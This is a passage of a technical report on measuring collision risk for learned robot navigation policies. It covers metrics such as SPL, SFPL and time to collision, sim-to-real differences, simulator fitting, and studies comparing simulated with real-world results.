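The specialist is safer only if fewer than about one trip in 230 goes through a maze. Its collision rate also depends heavily on the weights given to each kind of route. If the true share of mazes is 15% rather than 5%, the specialist's rate nearly triples, while the combined policy's rises by about a third. Developers who are unsure of the weights should publish the rate for each kind of route so that customers can apply their own.

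It is usually better to run plenty of episodes of each kind and weight the results by the site's proportions afterwards. If the test itself followed a 90/10 mix, a sample of 1,000 episodes would include only about 100 mazes, where most of the specialist's collisions happen.

A low collision rate per episode can still mean frequent collisions. At 200 trips a day, a rate of 1% means an average of two collisions a day, and only about 13% of days would have none. At the 90/10 site, the specialist would collide about 20 times a day and the combined policy two or three times.

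This conversion assumes that a warehouse trip carries the same risk as a test episode. Jestel and colleagues' simulated floors are at most 20 metres across. If a longer warehouse trip equalled ten such episodes, each with an independent 1% risk of collision, 9.6% of trips would include a collision, or about 19 trips a day. Where trip lengths vary, developers should also report collisions per kilometre.

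### What to measure

No single measure covers both how often the robot hits something and how dangerous its driving is.

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of episodes in which the robot reaches the goal in time, usually without a collision | Whether the failures were collisions or delays |
| Collision rate | Share of episodes with at least one collision | How hard the contact was, and whether there were more |
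| Timeout rate | Share of episodes that run out of time | Whether the robot was waiting sensibly or stuck |
| Success weighted by path length (SPL) | Success, with a deduction for detours | How close the robot came to obstacles |
| Clearance | Smallest distance between the robot and an obstacle | How fast the robot was moving at that moment |
| Time to collision | Time until contact if everyone kept their present speed and direction | Close passes on parallel paths, and sudden turns |
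| Impact speed | Speed at which the robot and the obstacle meet | How often collisions happen |

Even whether a run counts as a success depends on thresholds. El-Hariry and colleagues use a goal radius of 0.1 metres instead of the common half metre, and in one of their tasks the robot must also face within 10 degrees of the right direction.

To calculate SPL, testers give each failed episode a score of 0 and each successful one the score

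$$\frac{L_{\text{shortest}}}{\max(L_{\text{shortest}},\,L_{\text{driven}})},$$

where $L_{\text{shortest}}$ is the length of the shortest path and $L_{\text{driven}}$ is the distance the robot drove. SPL is the average of these scores. A robot that drives 12.5 metres when the shortest path is 10 metres scores 0.8 for that trip. Cutting corners raises the score, so a policy with a higher SPL may pass closer to racks and people.

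Time to collision can reveal danger in a test without any collisions. Suppose the warehouse robot and a person are 3.1 metres apart and heading straight towards each other, the robot at 1.5 metres per second and the person at 1.6. They will meet in one second, but the robot needs 1.5 seconds to stop. If the person steps aside at the last moment, the collision count stays at zero. Testers need to measure clearance as well, because a person who walks past on a parallel path 5 centimetres from the robot is not on course to touch it, so the time to collision is infinite.

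Impact speed indicates how severe a collision is. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a robot that hits a fixed object at 1.5 metres per second carries 25 times as much energy as it would at 0.3. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* recommends most of the measures in the table, as well as separate counts of collisions with walls and with people, but does not list impact speed.

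### What counts as a collision

In their real-world tests of EA-Nav, Zhang and colleagues treated cardboard boxes as fixed obstacles and counted a frontal collision with one as a failure. They treated a road barrier as movable and let the robot touch it. Allowing some contact can be reasonable, since a warehouse robot may have to push through a plastic strip curtain. But anyone who then claims "no collisions" has to state which contacts the testers allowed and how they scored glancing contact with a box.

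A run could count as a success despite a collision, as it could in Hodge and colleagues' simulator. In one setting, the competing method iPlanner had a success rate of 20% and a collision rate of 100% over five trials. If success had required avoiding collisions, its success rate would have been zero.

Counting every contact creates different problems. Li and colleagues object that a policy with the same risk per metre collects more collisions on a longer route, and that a robot sliding along a wall for several metres may register only one collision. They propose a measure called SFPL, which is the share of the driven distance that is free of contact:

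$$\text{SFPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_t (1-\alpha_{i,t})\,\delta_{i,t}}{p_i}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of trials, $p_i$ is the distance the robot drove in trial $i$, $\delta_{i,t}$ is the part of that distance it covered in time step $t$, and $\alpha_{i,t}$ is 1 if the robot is touching something during that step and 0 otherwise. In their comparison, a path with 12 collisions scored lower (0.726) than one with 13 (0.842) because the robot slid along obstacles for more of its distance.

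SFPL can reveal contact that success rates miss. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a policy reached every goal both in simulation and on the real robot, but its SFPL was 0.80 in simulation and 0.51 in reality. The real robot was therefore touching something for about half the distance it drove, though this result comes from only two trials.

However, SFPL is a poor measure of danger to people. If the warehouse robot hits someone's ankle at 1.5 metres per second on a 20-metre trip, and the contact lasts one step of 0.1 seconds, the trip still scores above 0.99. A robot that pushes against a person without moving loses no score, because it covers no distance. For a safety claim, testers should count episodes with any prohibited contact, and record the duration and impact speed of each contact separately.

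### How timeouts can flatter a timid policy

A policy that never moves has a collision rate of zero. A policy that often hesitates until time runs out also collides less because it moves less, but this is harder to notice.

Wu and colleagues gave their simulated robots 15 seconds for the 11.3-metre trip, so a robot had to average at least 0.75 metres per second. When each network received the last five observations, a policy built on an LSTM, an older type of network with memory, succeeded in 25.3% of episodes and timed out in 48.2%. Their own network, StratMamba, succeeded in 69.9% and timed out in 0.2%.

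Wu and colleagues do not report collision rates. The remaining failures, which include collisions, make up 26.5% of episodes for the LSTM policy and 29.9% for StratMamba. The LSTM policy therefore looks slightly safer per episode, but it had about 105 of these failures for every 100 successful trips, compared with 43 for StratMamba. An operator who needs 200 successful deliveries a day would see far more of these failures with the LSTM policy.

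Timeouts do not always explain a low collision rate. In Jestel and colleagues' mazes, the maze specialist collided less than the combined policy (2.8% against 4.2%) but timed out more (22.1% against 19.1%). Excluding timed-out episodes, the collision rates are 3.6% and 5.2%, so the specialist still collides less. The comparison remains uncertain because the timed-out episodes might have ended in collisions if they had continued. Testers can check this by rerunning those episodes with a longer time limit.

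### Tests around people

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* sets out eight principles for robots that move among people. Besides safety, they include comfort, politeness and legibility, which means moving so that people can tell where the robot is going. A robot that repeatedly passes within 10 centimetres of people at full speed may meet its collision limit and still frighten them. The guidelines therefore recommend using simulation to filter out bad policies and then surveying people about the robot with validated questions.

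They also recommend publishing distributions alongside averages. An average clearance of 0.8 metres could come from 20 passes that all left about that much room, or from 19 passes at 0.84 metres and one collision.

The choice of people also affects a test's results. Researchers who contributed to the guidelines described robots that had a good record around their developers but then collided with visitors. A later review suggested that the developers had unconsciously learned to keep their distance. A warehouse test with only the robotics team could likewise underestimate the collision rate around temporary staff and visiting drivers.

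For real-world tests, the guidelines call for protective measures such as a safety layer that blocks dangerous commands or a supervisor who can stop the robot. Testers then have to record each intervention as a separate outcome. Otherwise, a run that the supervisor stopped just before contact would count as collision-free.

### Standard physical tests

ISO 18646-2 describes navigation tests that measure how accurately and repeatably a mobile service robot reaches a commanded position and heading, and how well it detects and avoids obstacles. The standard does not cover verifying or validating safety requirements, so good results on its tests do not establish that a robot is safe.

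Committee F45 of ASTM International, another standards organisation, writes test methods for automated industrial vehicles. In F3244, a vehicle drives through a defined space with limited clearance. In F3265, an obstacle appears in the vehicle's path within the range at which its safety sensors should trigger a stop, and testers use video and a grid to measure how much kinetic energy the vehicle loses. This comes much closer to measuring impact severity than a success rate does. Companion practices cover how to record test conditions, including lighting, floor surface and the vehicle's configuration.

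Tests like these are easy to repeat, which makes them useful for comparing robots and for checking one after a repair. They can also include things a simple simulator lacks, such as a real glass door or an empty pallet below the scanner's beams. But a few runs on a standard course do not reproduce the warehouse's mix of routes and people, so they cannot provide its collision rate.

### What a test report must disclose

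A reader needs at least the following to work out which claim a set of results can support:

- the exact policy, robot and sensors, and whether a safety device or supervisor could intervene
- how the testers chose the routes, and how many episodes they ran on each kind
- which maps the developers used for training, for choosing a checkpoint and for the final test
- how many training runs there were, and how the developers chose the policy they tested
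- the definition of a collision, including permitted contacts and whether the first contact ends the episode
- the time limit, with successes, collisions, timeouts and interventions counted separately for each kind of route
- the distribution of clearances, and the impact speed of every collision
- who or what played the part of pedestrians, and whether they made way for the robot

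## Why does a policy behave differently on a real robot?

A real robot may brake, steer, sense or compute differently from the simulated one. Any of these differences can cause a collision that the simulated tests would not show, so even a complete test report can be misleading.

### Where the differences come from

The warehouse robot's wheels can slip on a wet floor. If this halves its braking, the robot needs 2.25 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, instead of 1.1 metres. A policy trained only on dry simulated floors may learn to start braking 1.5 metres from a pallet. On the wet floor, the robot would then hit the pallet at almost 0.9 metres per second.

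Motors also take time to reach a commanded speed. *EIDA* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a simple motion model to train a policy for a wheeled robot, then tested the policy in a simulator with more realistic physics. In one run, the robot drifted sideways, corrected its heading abruptly and swung its rear into an obstacle.

Simple simulators also model contact crudely. A robot that touches an obstacle stays where it was or slides along the surface. If the penalty for contact is small, the policy can learn to skim along the racks. The simulator would record only a light brush against the rack, but a corner of the real robot might catch on a rack post and swing the robot into someone in the aisle.

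Simulated sensor noise often changes at random from one reading to the next, so errors rarely persist. Xu and colleagues, for example, hide each detected moving obstacle from the policy with a probability of 30%. If each reading is independent, the chance of five misses in a row is about 1 in 400. A real detector, however, may miss a person in dark clothing in every image until the robot hits them.

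Errors in the robot's position estimate matter most for obstacles that it can avoid only by using its map, such as a guard rail too low for the scanner to detect. If the route passes 15 centimetres from the rail and the estimate is off by 20 centimetres, the robot can hit the rail. In a simulator that supplies the exact position, the robot would pass safely every time.

Computing each action also takes time. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a robot turning at 1 radian per second turns 17 degrees too far. In a narrow aisle, it may then correct too late in the other direction and weave into a rack. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) notes that differences in delay can remain even with high-fidelity simulators.

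Appearance affects only policies that use cameras, but the effect can be drastic. In *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Truong, Chernova and Batra (2021) added noise to a simulated robot's colour and depth images. A policy that reached its goal in every episode with clean images did so in only 7% to 11% of episodes with noisy ones. In a warehouse, glare on plastic film could make a wrapped pallet look unlike any pallet in the training images.

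Some situations that a real robot meets hardly ever occur in the simulator. In *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments*, Bono, Poirier and colleagues (2024) found that their wheeled office robot gave up too quickly when it got stuck at a doorway, probably because this rarely happened in training. They therefore cleared the network's memory every 10 seconds in the real tests. But clearing the memory could also make a robot forget a person who has just walked behind a rack, and simulated tests without the resets would not show any resulting collision.

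Xu and colleagues compared several of these causes by adding errors to a simulation with moving obstacles. Missed detections lowered the success rate of a policy trained without errors by more than 5 percentage points. Noise, delays and altered motor response each lowered it by roughly 1 to 3 points. All the errors together lowered it by more than 10 points, and by more than 15 among the densest obstacles. The ranking depends on how large the researchers made each error, so it could differ for another robot.

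### Measuring the robot and fitting the simulator

Developers can reduce some of these differences through system identification, which means adjusting the simulator to match how the robot responds to commands. They send the robot known commands, record its motion and fit an equation's parameters to the recordings. They then check the equation's predictions on recordings they did not use for fitting.

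Silveira and colleagues sent a grid of speed commands to Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, and measured its actual speeds with a motion-capture system. They fitted a cubic polynomial that converts commanded speeds into actual ones. The polynomial can account for a robot that always moves more slowly than commanded, but not for the time the robot takes to reach its speed.

Bono and colleagues' model includes that time. If $v$ is the robot's speed and $v^*$ the commanded speed, then

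$$\ddot{v} = f^2\,(v^* - v) - 2\zeta f\,\dot{v}.$$

The parameter $f$ sets how quickly the robot responds, and $\zeta$ sets how strongly it damps any overshoot. Each has separate values for speeding up and slowing down, and for driving and turning, which makes eight parameters. The policy issues three commands per second, and each takes effect one step after the observation it is based on, so the policy learns to allow for a delay of a third of a second. The simulated position estimates also include added errors.

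They compared this policy with two others that trained without the motion model:

| Commands and motion in training | Success in its own training simulator | Success in the simulator with measured motion | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed moves of 25 cm and turns of 10 degrees | 92.7% | 58.2% | 15% |
| Speed commands, instant response | 98.0% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Speed commands, measured response | 97.4% | 97.4% | 40% |

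Each simulated figure covers 2,500 episodes and each real one only 20, so the third policy's advantage on the real robot (8 successes against 4 and 3) could be chance. The second policy's drop from 98.0% to 0.8% is much stronger evidence that motor response matters. Even with accurate motion, the third policy succeeded in only 8 of 20 episodes in the real office, compared with all 20 in the simulated one. Given the same commands, the simulated and real robots followed similar paths, so sensing, localisation and blocked doorways are more likely than motion to explain the remaining gap. The success rates do not measure how often the robot hit something.

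Qian and colleagues fitted two models for each robot, one to predict how the robot moves and one to predict the speed that its own software reports to the policy. About 44 minutes of recorded driving were enough to fit the models for the Go2, a four-legged robot from Unitree. A policy trained with these models then got the real Go2 to its goal without a collision in all 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 for a policy trained with the simulator's standard motion model.

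The new policy also received a short history of reported speeds, so better motion modelling alone may not explain the difference. In simulated tests of the wheeled robot, the fitted motion model alone raised success only from 71.7% to 73.3%. Adding the history and the model of reported speed raised it to 81.7%. Calculating the reported speed from the predicted motion instead lowered success to 53.0%. A simulator therefore has to reproduce the robot's measurements of its motion as well as the motion itself.

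### Varying what nobody can measure exactly

A fitted model describes the robot on the day of the measurement, but tyres wear, loads change and floors get wet. Domain randomisation therefore draws new simulator parameters for each episode. Let $\xi$ stand for a set of parameters, such as friction, delay and noise, and let $p(\xi)$ be the distribution that the developers choose. Training then searches for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

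$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; \pi, \xi\right]\right].$$

The inner average is the policy's expected score with one set of parameters, and the outer average runs over all the sets.

Xu and colleagues randomly sampled sensing delays of up to 0.1 seconds and command delays of up to 0.04 seconds. They also varied the strength of the speed controller by up to 40% in either direction, which gave response times between 0.32 and 1.12 seconds. After further training with these and other errors, a policy with two seconds of history succeeded in 94.1% of simulated tests with the same kinds of error, up from 90.5%. The success rate of a policy without history fell from 92.9% to 77.3% after this training, possibly because a single observation does not show how quickly the robot is responding.

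A policy can score well on average and still fail under the worst parameters. Suppose 99% of training episodes have dry floors and 1% have wet ones. A fast policy scores 10 points on dry floors, but always collides on wet floors and loses 10. A cautious policy scores 9 points on both. The fast policy averages 9.8 points, so training favours it over the cautious one.

The policy also gets little training on rare combinations of parameters. If five parameters vary independently, all five fall in their worst tenth in only one episode in 100,000. Developers could train for the worst case instead of the average, but they would have to find the worst parameters, and the policy might become too slow to be useful.

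Values outside the training range do not affect the objective. If braking deceleration varies between 0.8 and 1.2 metres per second squared in training, two policies can earn the same score even if one of them would always collide on an oily floor that allows only 0.4. Widening the range can help, but Truong, Chernova and Batra warn that too wide a range makes the task much harder to learn, while too narrow a range leaves a gap between simulation and reality.

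### Correcting images and motion from recorded data

Truong, Chernova and Batra used recorded data to train two correction networks. One converts the robot's camera images into the simulator's style, so the policy receives images like those it trained on. The other predicts the difference between simulated and real motion, and the simulator applies this correction while the policy trains further. If the robot gets a new camera, only the image network has to be retrained.

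With both kinds of noise present, the corrections raised the success rate from 8–32% to at least 99%. They needed 5,000 recorded steps, or about 7 hours of driving. In one setting, training directly on the target robot would have taken about 585,000 steps, or 836 hours, to reach the same driving efficiency.

However, the "real" robot in these experiments was a second simulator with added noise. Without that noise, the corrected policy succeeded less often than the original in two of three settings, at 80% and 85% instead of 100%. A network that removes noise from images could also remove a thin pole, so developers would need to test it with small obstacles.

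### Copying the real place

A digital twin reduces differences in layout and appearance between the simulation and one real site. *VR-Robo* (2025) reconstructs real scenes as photorealistic simulations in which the robot can touch objects. After Bono and colleagues trained their policy further in a 3D scan of the office building, it succeeded in 11 of 20 real episodes. It succeeded in 12 of 20 after they rearranged the furniture, so it did not seem to depend on the scanned arrangement.

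Abi Hana and colleagues made their twin look more realistic with Cosmos, an NVIDIA model that turns simulated footage into photorealistic video while preserving shapes and movements. They made a photorealistic copy of every simulated episode and trained the camera-processing part of the policy on both the originals and the copies. This produced the policy that did far better in the real building despite similar results in the twin. But realistic images cannot correct errors in simulated braking or delay, and a twin becomes outdated when somebody moves the racks.

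### Continuing to train on the robot

Fine-tuning on hardware means continuing to train the policy with data from the real robot. Silveira and colleagues do this last, after system identification, a simple simulator and a more detailed one. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes a race car that overshot its goal because the simulator modelled drifting inaccurately. Fine-tuning can correct such faults, and it made a four-legged robot in the same study more stable.

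Fine-tuning on the real robot is less suited to teaching it to avoid rare collisions, because the developers have to prevent those collisions during training. Collision rates measured before fine-tuning also no longer apply.

### Does a more realistic simulator help?

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, found that policies transferred better to a real robot when the simulator modelled the physics of motion less realistically. They trained depth-camera policies for three four-legged robots in two kinds of simulation. The simpler kind moved the robot straight to the position implied by its commanded speed. The other calculated joint forces and ground contact 240 times per second. Both used 3D scans of real buildings.

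The researchers then tested Spot on five routes through an office lobby and in a simulated copy of it. They trained three policies of each type, so each real-world success rate in the table covers 15 episodes. They left Spot's own collision avoidance on for safety, which acted at 10 centimetres. They also counted how often the robot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle.

| Training simulator | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Close approaches per real episode |
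|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, with physics | 60% | 40% | 41.2 |
| iGibson, with physics | 20% | about 67% | 12.9 |
| Habitat, without physics | 93% | 100% | 3.1 |
| Habitat, without physics but with measured motion errors | 80% | 100% | 2.8 |

Truong and colleagues give two explanations. First, simulation without physics is faster, so in one comparison the policies trained without physics got ten times as much practice in less than half the training time. Second, the policies trained with physics adapted to the flaws of their simulator. For the smallest robot, one such policy's success rate fell from 49.8% to 22.3% when the researchers moved it to the other physics simulator.

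The experiment does not show that accurate physics would be harmful. The physics simulators used a walking controller that followed commands poorly on some robots, while the real Spot used its manufacturer's controller, which the researchers could not copy. Spot also moved at no more than 0.5 metres per second, a speed from which a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared stops within 13 centimetres. A simulator that stops it instantly therefore makes only a small error, compared with 1.1 metres for the warehouse robot at 1.5 metres per second.

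More recently, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that more photorealistic training images consistently raised robot arms' success rates in the real world, while accurate physics helped less. This is compatible with Truong and colleagues' result because they simplified only the motion and kept the scanned buildings.

The case for detailed wheel physics is less clear. Abi Hana and colleagues compared a simulator that moves the iw.hub directly with one that models its wheels and acceleration limits. The direct version had equal or higher success rates in all five simulated environments, by up to 9 percentage points. They still chose the wheel model because it is closer to the real robot, but they did not compare the two on hardware.

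A simple motion model fitted to measurements seems the best-supported choice for a wheeled robot. It runs almost as fast as a model without physics, and it includes the braking and delays that matter at higher speeds. Photorealistic images may be necessary for a policy that uses a camera, but they are of little use for one that uses lidar.

### A simulator for training and a simulator for measuring

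A simulator can be good for training and still give the wrong collision rate. In Truong and colleagues' experiment, adding measured motion errors lowered success in simulation from 93% to 80%, while success on the real robot stayed at 100%. The added errors may have taught the policy to take fewer risks, but the simulation understated its success on the real robot. The two physics simulators also ranked their policies in the opposite order to the real tests, although with 15 real episodes each this could be chance.

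Developers can make dangers more common or more severe in training than they are at the site, but when they measure a collision rate, the dangers must match the site in frequency and severity. For example, they might train the warehouse robot with braking anywhere between 0.4 and 1.2 metres per second squared, but test it with braking values recorded in the warehouse, each used as often as it occurs there. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) argues that realistic images are as important for evaluating camera policies as for training them.

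*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes a simulator for evaluating robot arms. The researchers judged it by how closely the success rates of different policies in simulation correlated with their real ones. A strong correlation helps developers choose between policies, but it does not establish a collision rate, because simulated and real collision rates would still correlate perfectly if every policy collided ten times as often in reality.

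## How well do simulation results predict real results?

Developers can check a simulator's predictions by running the same policies on the same routes in the simulator and in the real place it models. Few navigation studies have done this, and their results range from close agreement to a complete reversal of the policies' ranking.

### Nine policies in one room

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested nine learned policies on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled research robot with a camera. They scanned a 6.5 by 10 metre room with three arrangements of cardboard boxes and loaded the scans into Habitat, a navigation simulator. In each arrangement, every policy drove five routes three times, both in the room and in its simulated copy. This gave 405 real episodes, which took 40.5 hours, and 405 matching simulated ones.

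To summarise the agreement, they calculated a sim-vs-real correlation. If policy $i$ scores $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ in reality, and $\bar s$ and $\bar r$ are the averages over all policies, the correlation is

$$\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}.$$

A value of 1 means that plotting the policies' real scores against their simulated scores gives a rising straight line. A value near 0 means that a better simulated score is almost no help in predicting the real score.

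Kadian and colleagues first used the simulator settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a competition held entirely in simulation. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. Almost all the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation was 0.60 for SPL, which scores success with a deduction for detours. When ranked by SPL, 9 of the 36 pairs of policies came out in the opposite order on the real robot.

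### Sliding along walls

The low correlation was largely due to the way Habitat handled collisions. A real LoCoBot stops when its bumper touches something, but a simulated robot that drove into a wall at an angle slid along it, and some policies learned to use this to get round corners. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so when a robot slid round a corner, its measured path cut through the wall and could be shorter than the shortest possible route.

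Three of the nine policies were trained with sliding on. In the original simulator, their average SPL was 0.77, compared with 0.63 for the other six. On the real robot, the averages were 0.61 and 0.55, so their lead was smaller than in simulation. Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but these three did reasonably well in the test room. Their weakness was clearer in simulated scans of larger buildings, where turning sliding off cut their average SPL from 0.61 to 0.34, and that of the other six from 0.63 to 0.46.

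The researchers then looked for simulator settings that better predicted the real results, testing sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination was no sliding and no movement error, which raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.60 to 0.875 for SPL. The number of pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five. Real robots never move perfectly, so the fact that zero error worked best suggests that the error model did not fit this robot.

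These figures probably overstate the improvement, because Kadian and colleagues used the same nine policies and the same room to choose the settings and to measure the gain. A fair test would apply the chosen settings to new policies in another building. Nine policies are also too few for a precise estimate. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.844 runs from about 0.4 to 0.97, and that doesn't account for the choice among 22 settings.

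The room was also easy to simulate. The robot used a lidar to locate itself and a camera to steer, and the researchers chose tall boxes because both sensors could detect them. Tables and chairs, which have just thin legs at the lidar's height, appeared only in the simulated buildings. An episode could count as a success with up to 40 collisions, so the 0.844 correlation for success does not measure whether the simulator predicts collisions.

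Sliding is still the usual setting in research on robots that follow written directions through scanned buildings. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six published systems on 1,839 simulated routes, with and without sliding. Turning sliding off lowered success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. OmniNav fell from first place to third, as its success rate dropped from 67.5% to 31.4%. Only three of the papers surveyed stated which setting they had used.

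With sliding on, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs included contact with an obstacle, depending on the system, and OmniNav had the highest share. Some programs record a collision only when the robot fails to move. Pham and colleagues found that this rule labeled 78% to 88% of the episodes with contact as contact-free. They did not use a real robot, so their results show how much the sliding setting matters but not how well simulation with or without sliding predicts real results.

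### Three ways of searching a home

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compared three methods for getting a wheeled robot to find objects, such as a couch or a potted plant, in six homes. The end-to-end method uses one network to turn camera images into movement commands. The modular method builds a map of the objects it recognises, and a learned policy uses the map to decide where to look next. The classical method builds the same map but always heads for the nearest unexplored area.

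| Method | Success in simulation | Success in six real homes |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |

The methods performed almost equally well in simulation, but one of them failed in more than three quarters of its episodes in the real homes. The simulated results come from 1,093 episodes in 20 other homes, and the real results come from 60 episodes per method.

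The drop from 77% to 23% overstates the loss for any single network because the two figures belong to different versions of the end-to-end method. The version tested in all six homes had scored only 48% in simulation. Gervet and colleagues had picked it after testing four versions in one real home and in a scanned copy of that home, with ten episodes each. The four versions succeeded in 8, 7, 6 and 5 of the simulated episodes and in 0, 0, 1 and 3 of the real ones, so the ranking was almost exactly reversed. Ten episodes are too few to be sure of the real order, but a fall from eight successes to none is hard to attribute to chance.

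The two versions that never succeeded in the real home relied on an object recogniser trained on simulated images. The recogniser helped them in the simulator, where images looked like the ones it was trained on, but hurt them in the home. The modular method depended less on how images looked because its exploration policy received only the map.

The causes of failure differed between simulation and real homes even when the success rates were similar. Five of the modular method's six real failures came from errors in the depth camera, such as reflections in mirrors or noise that made an open doorway look blocked. Depth measurements in the simulator were perfect, so none of the simulated failures could have this cause. More than half of them came from unrecognised objects, often because the scan had distorted the objects. A developer who used the simulated failures to decide what to fix first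 would have worked on object recognition, which caused none of the failures in the real homes.

Gervet and colleagues also report a "Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient", but calculate it from the outcomes of one policy's individual episodes. Their 0.70 for the modular method therefore can't be compared with Kadian and colleagues' 0.844, which measures agreement across policies. They also allowed up to 20 collisions in a successful episode, so these results don't test whether simulation predicts collision rates either.

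### A warehouse robot and its digital twin

The Idealworks and NVIDIA study by Abi Hana and colleagues does report collisions. In all three of its learned policies, a base network first learned to imitate demonstrations by Nav2, the conventional navigation software. A second network was then trained with reinforcement learning to correct the base network's commands, gaining 2,000 points for reaching the goal and losing 1,000 for a collision.

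The policies differ in their training data. The "general" policy trained only in NVIDIA's simulated environments. The "twin" policy trained in a digital twin of the Idealworks test centre. The "photorealistic" policy trained in the same twin, but its base network also learned from photorealistic copies of the simulated images.

Each policy made about 30 real trips per scenario on the iw.hub. For the scenarios without moving obstacles, the researchers built a replica inside the digital twin, with the same obstacles, starts and goals, and ran each policy 300 times. In each cell of the table below, the first number is from the replica and the second is from the real building. Times are averages over successful trips only.

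| Scenario | Policy | Success | Collisions per trial | Seconds to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | General | 90.3% → 100% | 0.09 → 0 | 8.5 → 41.3 |
| | Twin | 93.0% → 100% | 0.07 → 0 | 9.2 → 38.2 |
| | Photorealistic | 92.0% → 100% | 0.08 → 0 | 10.0 → 27.0 |
| Narrow aisles | General | 87.7% → 83.3% | 0.12 → 0 | 14.0 → 21.1 |
| | Twin | 99.7% → 96.8% | 0.003 → 0 | 14.3 → 16.5 |
| | Photorealistic | 98.7% → 100% | 0.01 → 0 | 15.7 → 13.5 |
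| Static obstacles | General | 51.3% → 6.7% | 0.49 → 0.28 | 14.4 → 277.7 |
| | Twin | 72.0% → 54.8% | 0.28 → 0 | 15.6 → 61.0 |
| | Photorealistic | 71.0% → 83.3% | 0.29 → 0.24 | 17.2 → 35.0 |

Abi Hana and colleagues warn against comparing the absolute success rates because the replica was not an exact copy, but they consider the order of the policies comparable. In the replica, as in reality, the general policy was the worst in the aisles and among static obstacles. However, its replica results gave little indication that it would almost never get past real obstacles.

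The replica could not distinguish the other two policies. They had trained on the same layouts, and the photorealistic images were meant to prepare the robot for real camera images. The replica showed both policies simulated images, so it could not measure the benefit of that preparation. Any test that leaves out the difference a method is designed to overcome will miss the method's benefit in the same way. Part of the difference between the two policies' real-world results may also come from chance in training, because each policy is a single trained network.

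The replica did not correctly predict even the order of the policies' travel times. In all three scenarios, the general policy was the fastest in the replica and the photorealistic policy was the slowest, but the order was reversed in the real building. The general policy's real average of 277.7 seconds past the obstacles is unreliable because few of those trips succeeded. However, the order was also reversed on the open floor, where every policy succeeded on every real trip.

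The replica also predicted the wrong kind of failure. Nearly every failed run in the replica was a collision. Among the real obstacles, the twin policy failed in almost half its trips but never collided, so all its failures were timeouts. One likely reason is that the replica did not simulate the real iw.hub's protective stops. From the replica alone, a developer would have expected the twin and photorealistic policies to collide equally often. In the building, the photorealistic policy succeeded more often but collided 0.24 times per trial, while the more cautious twin policy had no collisions.

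The figure of 0.24 collisions per trial seems to conflict with the paper's rule that a collision ends a trial as a failure. The photorealistic policy failed in only 16.7% of these trials, so it should have had at most 0.17 collisions per trial. Either some trials contained several contacts or some counted as successes despite a contact. The policy's exact collision rate is therefore uncertain, but it was still higher than the twin policy's rate of zero.

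Several real-world results have no simulated counterpart. The replica had no moving obstacles. When other robots crossed the real iw.hub's path, the three policies succeeded in 71.4%, 80.0% and 83.3% of trials, with 0.07 to 0.10 collisions per trial. The photorealistic policy was again the most successful, but it took an average of 6.2 seconds to slow down or turn after a robot entered its path, about twice as long as the others. For the distant goal behind an obstruction, the policies ran in the replica without the route planner that the real robot used, so the two sets of results come from different systems.

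The production stack's perfect record in the real building is evidence that the conventional software was safer than the learned policies on these routes. But the study did not test the stack in the replica, so we can't tell whether simulation would have led to the same conclusion.

### Other recent navigation tests

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) tests whether a simulator can predict individual failures. A small rover follows a track marked with coloured tape, using a neural network to convert camera images into steering commands. The researchers added small patches of noise to the images and recorded whether the rover left the track. They chose 60 noise patterns, about half of which had caused failures in simulation, and compared two simulated runs of each pattern with one run on the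 real rover.

| | Real rover failed | Real rover stayed on track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover failed | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on track | 28 | 31 |

When the simulated rover failed, the real one also failed in 95% of comparisons. But when the simulated rover completed its run safely, the real one still failed in 28 of 59 comparisons (47%), so a simulated success was weak evidence that the real rover would be safe.

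This result probably understates how well a closely matched simulator could predict real results. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which left the rover less room to recover. The 120 comparisons also use only 60 real runs, each counted twice. Still, a warehouse robot may face a similar mismatch if its real aisles are narrower than the simulated ones.

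Simulators can also underestimate real performance. *GASE* (2026) describes a navigation policy that succeeded less often in a reconstructed scene than on the real robot, because the simulator had stricter collision criteria. A developer therefore can't assume that simulation results err in a consistent direction.

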